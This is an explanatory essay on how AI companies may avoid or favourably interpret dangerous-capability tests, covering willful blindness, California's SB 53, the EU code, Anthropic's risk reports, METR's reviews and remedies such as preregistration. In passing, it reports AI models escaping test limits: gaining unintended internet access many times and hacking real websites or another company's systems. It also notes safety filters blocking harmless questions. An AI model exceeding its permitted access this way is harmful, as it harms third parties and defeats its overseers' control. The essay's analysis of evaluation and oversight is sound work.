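Governments could demand both testing and disclosure if they knew exactly which tests to require, but regulators rarely know that much. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of American bicycle makers, who must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test for 30 minutes of exposure to a flame, but not for toxic smoke. *Test Design*, a 2019 economics article, finds that simple pass/fail certificates tend to dominate the market when sellers choose the test themselves. It also finds that a higher standard for passing could give buyers better information and reduce spending on tests.

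### Willful blindness

The legal doctrine of willful blindness limits what people can gain by avoiding incriminating knowledge. It lets a court treat someone who deliberately avoided learning a fact as if she had known it. This matters when a law punishes only people who acted knowingly. For example, a courier who suspects that a suitcase contains drugs and deliberately doesn't open it could be treated as if she had known about the drugs.

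The US Supreme Court set out two conditions for treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. In that case, a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court held that this counted as knowing that the company was infringing a patent.

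Both conditions limit how far the doctrine could apply to an AI company. The company in the example sees a 30% chance of danger, which a court might not consider a high probability, even though a 30% chance that a model could help cause a pandemic would be alarming. Failing to run a test is also weaker evidence of a deliberate step than cancelling one after an early warning. And the doctrine doesn't create a general duty to test.

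The willful blindness doctrine also doesn't cover motivated reasoning. A manager who has persuaded herself that the model is safe doesn't believe that danger is highly probable, so the doctrine's first condition isn't met. The doctrine is therefore more lenient toward people who deceive themselves than toward people who know what they are avoiding. Both can be liable for negligence, which is judged by what a reasonable person would have done.

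### What California requires

California's main law on advanced AI, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), usually called SB 53, applies in full to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, assesses models against them and uses outside evaluators. When the company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it conducted under the framework and of their results.

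SB 53 leaves each company to decide in its own framework which tests to run, how thorough they must be and what result should stop a release. Breaking the framework can cost up to $1 million per violation, so a company has a reason to keep its promises vague. Each fine is small, though, at no more than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

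The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. Sincere self-deception isn't a sufficient defence, because the statement must also have been reasonable. But a company that ran only an easy test can truthfully report that the model passed it, and the attorney general would have to show that the report was misleading.

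SB 53 also protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities. This makes it riskier for managers to discuss avoiding a test. But the staff need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, and without a test they may have little evidence.

A California Assembly committee analysis called the bill a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than one the governor vetoed in 2024. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that transparency alone is not enough. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report on all three laws by the think tank AEI, defends transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

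*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future policy, in which the government trusts companies to manage their risks but checks their claims. The disclosure models reveal a weakness in that plan, since companies that choose what to look for also influence what evidence the government gets. But a fixed list of tests could soon be useless, because AI models quickly outgrow them. Ziosi concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI models, which would make the state less dependent on companies' choices.

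### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and the European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce this requirement on 2 August 2026. The Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a voluntary way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess a model fully before putting it on the market, and to proceed only if they determine its risks are acceptable.

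This comes close to presuming that an untested model is dangerous. The code also sets a standard for the tests. Testers must elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as likely misusers could. They should have enough time, meaning at least 20 business days for most risks. Companies must send the EU's AI Office all relevant results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Random sampling makes it harder for a company to show only reassuring examples.

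Each company still defines acceptable risk for itself, and it can skip outside evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified, or if the model is "similarly safe" to an earlier one. In the first case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty. In the second, it must run simple benchmarks and find no material increase in ability, and there must be no "known differences" that could foreseeably make the new model materially riskier.

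A company that examines its new model less closely will know of fewer differences between it and the earlier model, which gives the company an incentive not to test. The code reduces this incentive by requiring a safety margin and by withholding the exemption if there are other reasonable grounds for concern. But if the earlier model went on sale before the code appeared in July 2025, it need not have had a full assessment, so the company may be comparing its new model with one it never tested to the same standard.

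Both sets of rules are less strict about models that a company uses only internally. The EU code requires its full assessment only before a model goes on the market, and lighter tests during development. SB 53 requires companies to regularly send summaries of any risk assessments of internal use to the state's emergency services office, but these summaries are confidential.

### What companies promise

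Companies' policies vary in how much testing they promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the 12 policies that companies had published by December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, nine specified when to run evaluations, and nine gave conditions for halting a release, but only seven committed to full elicitation. xAI's policy described thresholds that the company "may utilize" but, by METR's count, made no commitment on elicitation or the timing of tests. These counts include firm and loose promises alike.

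| | Leaving a test out | Running it weakly | Withholding the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The company can leave it out of its framework | No minimum standard for elicitation | Summaries only, with redactions for trade secrets and security |
| EU code | No outside evaluation needed for "similarly safe" models | Companies can dispute what counts as state of the art | Regulators get the results, but the public may get only a brief summary or nothing |
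| Company policy alone | The company can change the policy | Five of 12 policies did not address elicitation | The company decides what to publish |

### Missing tests and missing results

In 2006, a US federal judge found that the major cigarette makers had informally agreed not to do certain biological research on smoking in their own laboratories. Smokers could have used the results against the companies in court.

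Nobody has published comparable evidence of an AI company agreeing not to look for risks, but missing results are common. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and hacking risks, but it did not publish the results. Amazon did some limited testing of its Nova models and did not publish the results either. Most other developers had apparently run no dangerous-capability evaluations by mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. SB 53 has since based that label on computing power rather than the company's opinion.

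These cases don't reveal a motive, because a company can have good reasons not to test. The test may cost too much. If the test in the example cost 0.6, the company would run it voluntarily only if L were above 8, so even a company that would never knowingly release a dangerous model might skip it. A test may also be too crude to tell a dangerous model from a safe one, in which case the result shouldn't change anyone's decision.

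Testing can be hazardous. A realistic trial of whether a model helps people make a dangerous virus might produce the virus. After its models broke into another company's systems during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company may welcome a stricter rule if it also applies to rivals who would otherwise gain by testing less, although OpenAI had a reputation to repair as well.

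How a company treats an untested model is better evidence of its motive for not testing than the reason it gives. If a test is too dangerous or too crude to run, the company still doesn't know whether the model is safe. A cautious company would restrict access or add the safeguards that a bad result would have required. A company that instead releases the model as though it had passed gets the full benefit of a good result without risking a bad one.

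## How have AI companies read unclear results?

A company that runs its tests still has to decide what the results mean. Outsiders usually see only the decision, but Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports and has let METR read some of the private evidence behind them. The best-documented cases therefore come from Anthropic, but this doesn't mean its judgment is worse than that of companies that disclose less.

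### A survey of 16 employees

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The company focused on AI research, the field it knows best, and treated the model's ability there as an early sign of what the model could do in other fields. It reasoned that if Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the risk was very low in every field.

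Most of Anthropic's tests of independent work were saturated by then, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the most important question, which was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

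Five of the 16 participants first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

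Even 16 sincere answers of "below 50%" would have been weak evidence that the ability was absent. For example, eleven employees might put the chance at 10% and the other five at 60%, which averages about 26%. If a conversation then persuaded those five to lower their estimate to 45%, all 16 would choose the lowest answer, though the average would fall only to about 21%. The chance of a catastrophe would be much smaller than that, but Anthropic's argument depended on ruling out the ability itself.

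Several features of the survey could have made the model look less capable than employees thought it was. Each also has an innocent explanation.

| What Anthropic did | Possible effect | Innocent explanation | Record that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made "below 50%" the lowest answer | Hid the difference between 1% and 49% | The authors wanted a simple yes or no | Earlier drafts of the questionnaire |
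| Asked about abilities "we don't expect to see" | Suggested which answer was normal | The authors were describing their own forecast | Answers from other staff to a neutral version |
| Contacted only the five who gave higher answers | Left mistakes in the low answers uncorrected | High answers were surprising and mattered most | A rule for follow-ups written before the survey, and the messages themselves |
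| Counted the missing answer as a no | Removed the last possible dissent | The employee had misread the question | The employee's own account |

All four choices favoured the answer that suited Anthropic, as one would expect from motivated reasoning. The follow-ups are the clearest sign of asymmetric scrutiny. If a quarter of the staff misread the question, about three of the eleven who gave the lowest answer probably did too, and some of them may have had a harder threshold in mind. METR had no reason to think the follow-ups put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them. It considered the coarse answer options a more serious problem.

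On the other hand, Anthropic had itself disclosed the five higher answers in the model's system card, the document a company publishes about a new model. It also gave METR the questions and warned that such assessments would become much more ambiguous. This openness is good evidence that the company wasn't trying to hide the disagreement, but weaker evidence against motivated reasoning, because people who have convinced themselves they are right see no reason to hide disagreement.

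METR concluded that the evidence was inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a risky field of science. Anthropic could not have known how those months would go when it wrote its report. METR says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original report alone. This outcome doesn't show that Anthropic's standard of proof was sound, because a lenient standard will usually give the right answer when the danger is low.

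Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but didn't, and it removed nothing from the review. METR expected the company to correct its account of the missing answer.

### Just under a factor of two

METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation. Research could still become dangerously fast if AI ran all the experiments while people chose the overall direction. Anthropic's policy as of July 2026 covers that possibility, because the company crosses its threshold for automated research if AI helps double the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company can also cross the threshold by building a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

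Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered its models up to July 15. The company said publicly that the speed-up was still less than twofold. It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, describes the company as noticeably less confident in that rating because its best tests had become saturated.

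The private version, which METR read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

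"Less than 2" and "about 2" both accurately describe 1.97, but they give readers different impressions. METR's later estimate for October had a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the July figure was about as uncertain, there was roughly a 46% chance that the true factor exceeded 2. That calculation doesn't account for Anthropic's view that its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

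In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed what it called an early warning threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. The organisations therefore disagreed less about what was most likely than about how much doubt to report. That doubt matters because an early warning is supposed to come before anyone is sure of the danger.

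The difference between the two versions looks like a choice of favourable description. It isn't motivated reasoning in the strict sense, because the people who wrote the private version plainly knew about the doubt. A good test would be how Anthropic would have described a figure of 2.03. If its drafts or earlier reports show that it would have called that "about 2", it was rounding in its own favour.

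The estimate itself may have been an honest attempt to interpret conflicting evidence. The August report covered an unreleased system, Model 2. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index of general ability, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Someone could stress the first result to play down the speed-up, or the second to raise the alarm.

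People outside the company also underestimated the speed-up. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities, but it found the results consistent with progress at roughly the usual rate. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside Anthropic, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If outsiders with no shares in the company made the same mistake, a financial motive isn't needed to explain the company's error.

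### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic was preparing to go public at the same time, and within about two weeks it changed what it told investors about the threshold.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 26 | Anthropic tells investors that it may not notice a significant acceleration until after it has happened |
| November 2 | It adds that this has already happened in the past, and says that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
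| November 5 | METR publishes its review of the August report and its own estimate for October |
| November 9 | Anthropic writes in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it doesn't think this model has met the threshold, but is uncertain |
| November 10 | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold, and drops a line saying that none of its current models had exceeded it |
| November 17 | It sets out plans to sell shares at $70 to $78 each |

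The statements of November 9 and 10 don't contradict each other, since the first was about a single model and the second about the company's overall pace. Anthropic's policy lets it rely on expected progress, as it did here. This is reasonable because by the time an acceleration shows up in test scores, the research behind it is already complete.

But the same policy was in effect in July. If Anthropic already expected its pace to double soon, it could have declared the threshold crossed in August. Its dated forecasts would show whether its expectations rose between July and November or it applied a different standard to similar expectations. METR saw forecasts for a future model, but Anthropic did not let it publish them.

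Anthropic had also revised its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons before the August report. Mowshowitz found the new research threshold harder to understand but acceptable. The revised policy took effect in the month that the report's coverage ended, so the people who chose the wording may already have had some idea of how close the company was to the thresholds. That wouldn't show that they wanted a particular result. Repeating the August assessment with the old wording would show whether the change affected the conclusion.

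A small difference in the wording of Anthropic's policy could change whether the current speedup counts. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current increase in pace. If progress is exactly twice as fast as before, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. If the trend also seems likely to bring further acceleration, this would count under Anthropic's policy, which requires only that AI plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. It would not count if the policy required AI to double the pace by itself.

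### What Anthropic removed

METR based its estimate for October on an unusually close look at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, held about 15 interviews and accepted no payment. AP (2026) summarised the result as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

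The result is less certain than that summary suggests. METR's main analysis found that scores on Anthropic's index of ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but METR would not have been surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave factors between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Progress at Anthropic may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger.

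METR had other evidence it thought more informative, but Anthropic removed most of it before publication. According to METR, Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because competitors would value a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research. Removing that information also protects the company from criticism, whatever the reason. The missing material includes forecasts and details of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge a decision based on expected progress. An outsider with no commercial interest could read the removed passages and say whether each would help a rival. If Anthropic removed reassuring and alarming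 evidence of equal commercial value equally often, a wish to look safe probably wouldn't explain the removals.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. It did this before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject, so it wasn't reacting to an unwelcome finding by METR. But the company presumably knew roughly what the result would be.

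METR has interests of its own. It depends on companies for access and acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

The public evidence includes informal polls in which Anthropic's employees said, on average, that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treats this as very loose evidence, but Cotra explains how it could fit with a doubling of overall progress. Progress comes partly from larger training runs, which AI has not sped up, so for overall progress to double, better methods would have to arrive about two to three times as fast. Finding better methods also takes computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times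 the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. As easy ideas run out, the labour needed rises further, perhaps to ten times.

The figures depend on a deliberately simple model, so the fit may be a coincidence. Employees were also rating their own company's tool, and pride in it may have raised their ratings. But in February, the company had used staff impressions to argue that a model was not very capable, so this pride doesn't always lead the company to officially rate its models as more capable.

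### When companies chose caution

Two decisions from 2025 suggest that AI companies don't always read unclear results in whatever way avoids extra work. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection against theft of the model and against people using it to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The company could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for these safeguards, as it had for earlier models, but it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed it.

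In July, OpenAI gave a "High" rating for biological risk to ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and use a computer on its own. Under OpenAI's policy, that rating was for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do so, but would apply the safeguards for a "High" rating as a precaution.

Both companies accepted unwelcome conclusions without proof, which fits honest uncertainty better than a simple wish to avoid safeguards. They may also have been following their existing beliefs, since several models in a row had come closer to the threshold and it would have been odd to assume that progress had stopped just short of it.

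But both companies could be cautious and still release their models. They paid for the safeguards, and the filters annoyed some customers by blocking harmless questions. Both had been preparing for such a decision, which also gave them a chance to show that their policies worked. A company might be less honest about an unwelcome answer if accepting it meant losing months of sales rather than switching on a filter.

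Records of when the safeguards became ready would help to separate these explanations. If a company tends to raise its estimate of the danger only once its safeguards are ready, the consequences of a higher estimate are probably influencing its judgment. The evidence for honesty would be much stronger if, before the safeguards were finished, staff had recorded doubt about whether the model had reached the threshold and the company had held the model back.

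Anthropic reached a more convenient conclusion about biology in November 2026, when it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold, which concerns novel biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz agreed in his review of the model but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

The revised wording of that threshold makes the judgment harder to interpret. Mowshowitz points out that the threshold depends only on whether a model could "substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to make such weapons. He thinks this is a reasonable main concern but worries about other routes to the same harm. For example, a model that let existing experts work much faster might increase the danger without replacing any of them.

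Anthropic adopted the narrower wording a few months before making a judgment that suited it, as one would expect if it were adjusting its standard to fit its models. But the narrower wording is also easier to test, and an outside critic with no obvious reason to flatter the company reached the same verdict. His agreement is limited evidence because he had to rely on what Anthropic published. Biologists could test whether the revision made a difference by scoring the same results against both wordings without knowing which was current.

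Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change or ignore one of their thresholds if a seemingly harmless model technically crosses it, but to act cautiously if an obviously dangerous model technically doesn't. He thinks most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's recent release decisions were good, but he still wants companies to honour thresholds even when doing so seems pointless, because people in a hurry to release a model are likely to find reasons why a rule shouldn't apply.

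### Reasons to exaggerate the danger

A company can also gain by making its models sound more dangerous than they are. The claim that AI has doubled the pace of research is a safety warning, but investors may also take it as a sign of a successful product. Anthropic plans to have AI improve AI, which makes the warning especially hard to separate from the good news for investors. At the proposed price, Anthropic would raise about $56 billion to $63 billion before fees from the shares it sells in the November offering.

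Other motives point in the same direction. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged AI companies to slow down, arguing that AI models were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors. Evidence of rapid acceleration supported his case. Companies that sell shares also have a legal reason to mention every serious risk, because investors who lose money can sue over a risk the company left out.

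Yet Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger in the same filing. He says it mentioned threats to human survival only briefly and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Investors may like rapid progress but dislike the thought that it could end in disaster.

Admitting that the threshold had been crossed also had fairly mild consequences for Anthropic. Zinner reports that under its policy, the company plans to respond by monitoring AI development more closely, doing ambitious security research and systematically checking its models' behaviour. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says that it can't commit to following those alone. The company thus had less reason to deny crossing this threshold than if crossing it had meant stopping work.

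With so many incentives, it is easy to explain any verdict after the fact. Someone could attribute "less than 2" in August to a wish to reassure the public, and "met" in November to a wish to impress investors. Motivated reasoning is a useful explanation only if we can tell in advance which answer the company would prefer. The preferred answer isn't clear for the November decision, but it is fairly clear for the staff survey, because a finding that Opus 4.6 could replace researchers would have required a much more extensive risk assessment.

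### Measuring the bias directly

No published study appears to have measured motivated reasoning inside an AI company. A series of public estimates offers an indirect test, because an unbiased estimate of a fixed quantity should be as likely to fall as to rise when new data arrive. Mowshowitz lists figures for Anthropic's speed-up that rose from at least 1.5 in September to about 1.7 and then to METR's 1.9. This rise is weak evidence of bias because there are only three figures, the first was a minimum, the pace itself may have been increasing, and the later figures included more unreleased models.

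Disclosure of bad news is another indirect sign. In August, Anthropic admitted that it had overlooked a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse for eleven months. It also revealed that a model had gained unintended access to the internet 141,006 times in one evaluation and had hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found this only after similar trouble at OpenAI prompted it to check its records. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for publishing much that it wasn't required to, but complains that it conceded several of his objections in the report and left its conclusions unchanged, which is what a biased reading of honestly reported facts might look like.

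A direct test would resemble the experiments with auditors and expert witnesses. Researchers could give evaluation staff the same unclear results, randomly labelled as coming from their own company's model or a rival's, and ask whether the model had crossed a threshold. If the staff knew nothing else about either model, any consistent difference would be hard to explain by prior knowledge. But researchers would need about 450 independent judgments in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap as modest as the one Moore and colleagues found among auditors (29% against 21%).

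## What reduces the bias when the evidence stays unclear?

A company often has to decide about a model before it can get clearer evidence. It can still reduce bias by controlling when its staff choose how to interpret a result, what they know at that point, and who checks their interpretation.

### Deciding in advance what each result will mean

The most direct remedy is to write down, before running the test, what each possible result would mean. Suppose a company plans a trial like the one with 153 novices, and would be worried by a model that doubled novices' chance of success at a typical laboratory task. It could commit to the following plan.

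| 95% range for how much AI multiplies success | Reading | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely below 2 | The trial rules out a doubling | Release with ordinary safeguards |
| Includes 2 | Unclear | Release only with stronger safeguards |
| Entirely above 2 | AI at least doubles success | Stronger safeguards and restricted access |

The real trial's range, 0.74 to 2.62, belongs in the middle row. That row matters most because a plan that covers only clear results leaves people free to interpret unclear ones however they like.

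Scientists call a written plan of this kind a preregistration. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 did. In psychology, Anne Scheel and two colleagues found that 96% of ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of papers that a journal had accepted based on the plan alone. Neither comparison isolates self-deception, because medicine changed in other ways after 2000 and journals that accept a plan can't later reject a dull result.

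People also depart from their plans. Ben Goldacre's team compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with their registered outcomes and found discrepancies that needed correcting in 58. A plan does little to reduce bias unless somebody checks the report against it. Plans can also go out of date. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because its most accurate tests changed so often. But a company that often changes its tests can still write down how it will interpret each result before running the test.

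Blind analysis helps when nobody can foresee what the data will look like. The analysts work on data that hide which answer the results favor, and see the real result only after they have settled their methods. Physicists sometimes add a secret number to their measurements and subtract it at the end. An AI company could have staff grade unlabelled answers from its new model, an old one and a rival's, and decide which runs to discard as faulty before anyone reveals the labels.

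Medicine provides good evidence for blinding. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected 21 trials in which some assessors knew which treatment each patient had received and others did not. The unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by an average of 36%, measured as an odds ratio. Blinding fails if the graders can guess the labels, which may be easy when a new model writes in a distinctive style or is much better than the others.

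### Judging before learning the incentive

Financial advisers gave less self-serving advice when they evaluated two investments before learning which one paid them a commission. In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, Silvia Saccardo and Marta Serra-Garcia (2023) asked whether people would choose that order for themselves. In experiments with more than 9,000 participants, about 30% preferred to limit their own ability to distort their beliefs, for instance by evaluating the investments before learning about the commission, which the researchers call a demand for moral commitment. But over 40% preferred the order that made distortion easier, even when it cost them money.

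Participants did not always get the order they had chosen, so the researchers could separate the effect of the order from differences between the people who chose each order. People who wanted to limit their own bias did so only if they judged before seeing the incentive, and people who wanted room to be biased used it only if they saw the incentive first. A voluntary rule would miss the people who most need it, which is a reason to require everyone to judge first.

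Incentives are hard to keep secret inside a company, where everybody knows whose model they are testing and roughly what a delay would cost. Judging the evidence first may therefore help them as little as it helped the auditors who knew their client from the start. Using unlabelled results or outside graders comes closer to the conditions of the experiment.

### Considering the opposite

Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a simpler remedy in *Considering the Opposite* (1984). Supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Without special instructions, people on each side rated the study that supported their view as better, and their views became more extreme. Telling people to be as fair as possible did not prevent this. It helped much more to tell them to ask, at each step, whether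 they would have given the same study the same rating if it had found the opposite.

The instruction to consider the opposite result probably works because it gives people something specific to do. People who are told to be fair generally think they already are, but asking them about the opposite result brings to mind objections they would not otherwise have looked for.

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff used the lawsuit over the injured motorcyclist and asked each side to list the weaknesses in its own case. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of pairs without the exercise. Warning people about self-serving bias didn't help, because they expected to find it in their opponents. Writing an essay in favour of the other side didn't help either, perhaps because people find it easy to argue a case they don't believe and then dismiss it.

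A company could ask whether it would have accepted the same survey or small trial if the result had been alarming. Answering no doesn't prove bias, since someone like Ben, the honest sceptic about coffee, also trusts a study less when its result surprises him. But he should be able to say what earlier evidence makes the result surprising.

### Checking good news as hard as bad

The argument for following up welcome and unwelcome answers equally comes more from arithmetic than from experiments. Suppose 20 of 100 employees think a model could replace a junior researcher, and one in ten on each side misreads the question and gives the opposite of the answer they mean. Then 26 will say it could (18 who mean it and 8 who don't).

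| Whom the company asks again | Employees finally recorded as saying it could |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 26 |
| Only those who said it could | 18 |
| Everybody | 20 |

Asking only the 26 gives a more accurate figure than asking nobody, so the people who do it can sincerely believe they have improved the data. But these follow-ups can only lower the figure, and it will fall further if anyone changes their answer under pressure.

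Checking all answers equally can waste effort, because surprising answers are more likely to be wrong. It takes less work to recheck all the surprising answers and a random quarter of the rest, then multiply the number of errors found in that quarter by four to estimate the total among the rest. The company has to choose the fraction beforehand, and the estimate will be rough if the sample is small.

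### Making disclosure the default

People are less likely to stay ignorant when they are shown the facts by default and have to opt out to avoid them. Grossman and Hua add that when ignorance is the default, people readily seek out the facts if not knowing no longer gives them an excuse. An observer who might inform or punish them also affected their choice in some experiments, but not all. Appeals to empathy and labelling the selfish act as corruption had no effect. Time pressure made ignorance more common, which is a concern for tests that a company runs just before a launch.

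In a company, this could mean sending each result to the board and an outside reviewer as soon as it exists, so that withholding it requires a signed decision. Anthropic's policy now has some of these features. Since July 2026, the company must say so whenever it redacts part of a public risk report, and it aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees must receive the complete report. The chief executive receives the report with staff criticisms and must pass both on to the board. But the July revision also reduced internal access, because the complete report previously had to go to all staff with ordinary clearance.

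Disclosure is less useful if a company can choose what to say. Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) try to change this in *STREAM (ChemBio)* by proposing a reporting standard, after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The standard covers written tests of chemical and biological knowledge and comes with a three-page template.

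Many of the questions in STREAM concern details such as the number of test items, the elicitation methods and how well human experts did. Others bear directly on motivated reasoning:

- What result would show that the model has the dangerous ability, or rule it out?
- What would prove the conclusion wrong, and did the company write that down in advance?
- How long did staff have to interpret the results before release?
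- Did anyone disagree about what the results meant?

If an answer would help an attacker, the company can give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which vouches for it in the report. McCaslin and colleagues stress that the standard measures the quality of the reporting, not of the test or the conclusion, so a company could answer every question honestly even if the test it chose was easy.

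Admitting a bias can even make it worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people advise others on the value of a jar of coins, and paid some advisers more if the person they advised guessed too high. Advisers who had to reveal this incentive inflated their advice more than those who didn't, and the people they advised did not discount it enough. The advisers may have felt that a fair warning entitled them to exaggerate. Seeing a company's results is therefore more useful to readers than being told that the company has a stake in them.

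### Who has to prove what

A company can also decide in advance what it will do if the evidence stays unclear. It can commit to adding safeguards unless it has strong evidence that a model hasn't crossed a danger threshold, rather than only when it has strong evidence that the model has. The company then has to ask "must I believe this?" about the model's safety, and an ambiguous result no longer lets it avoid adding safeguards.

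Suppose the threshold is a doubling in the pace of research, and the company's estimates have a standard error of 0.3, slightly less than METR's for October. The table gives the chance that the company acts. The two strict rules require 95% confidence.

| True speed-up | Must show danger | Follows its best estimate | Must rule out danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0% | 0.4% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 0.1% | 5% | 49% |
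| 1.8 | 1% | 25% | 83% |
| 2.2 | 17% | 75% | 99% |
| 2.5 | 51% | 95% | Almost 100% |

If the true figure is 2.2, a company that must show danger will miss it 83% of the time, while a company that must rule out danger will miss it only 1% of the time. But if the true figure is 1.5, the second company will raise a false alarm about half the time. Roughly speaking, acting on a 5% chance of danger makes sense if missing a dangerous model is at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be true if the model could help cause a pandemic, but it is much less obvious for smaller harms, and false alarms also delay useful models.

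Bias can then affect the judgment of what counts as ruled out. If the company persuades itself that its standard error is 0.15 when it is really 0.3, it will act on estimates above 1.75 instead of 1.51. If the true figure is 2.2, its chance of missing the danger rises from 1% to 7%. The estimate itself doesn't have to change, and outsiders may find an argument about standard errors harder to follow than one about danger.

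Anthropic moved towards the stricter rule in October 2024, when it began to require a positive case that its models were far enough from its thresholds. The same revision dropped the tests specified in advance, which made it less clear what would meet this heavier burden of proof. The company's current policy calls for a "strong argument" that risks are low, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate.

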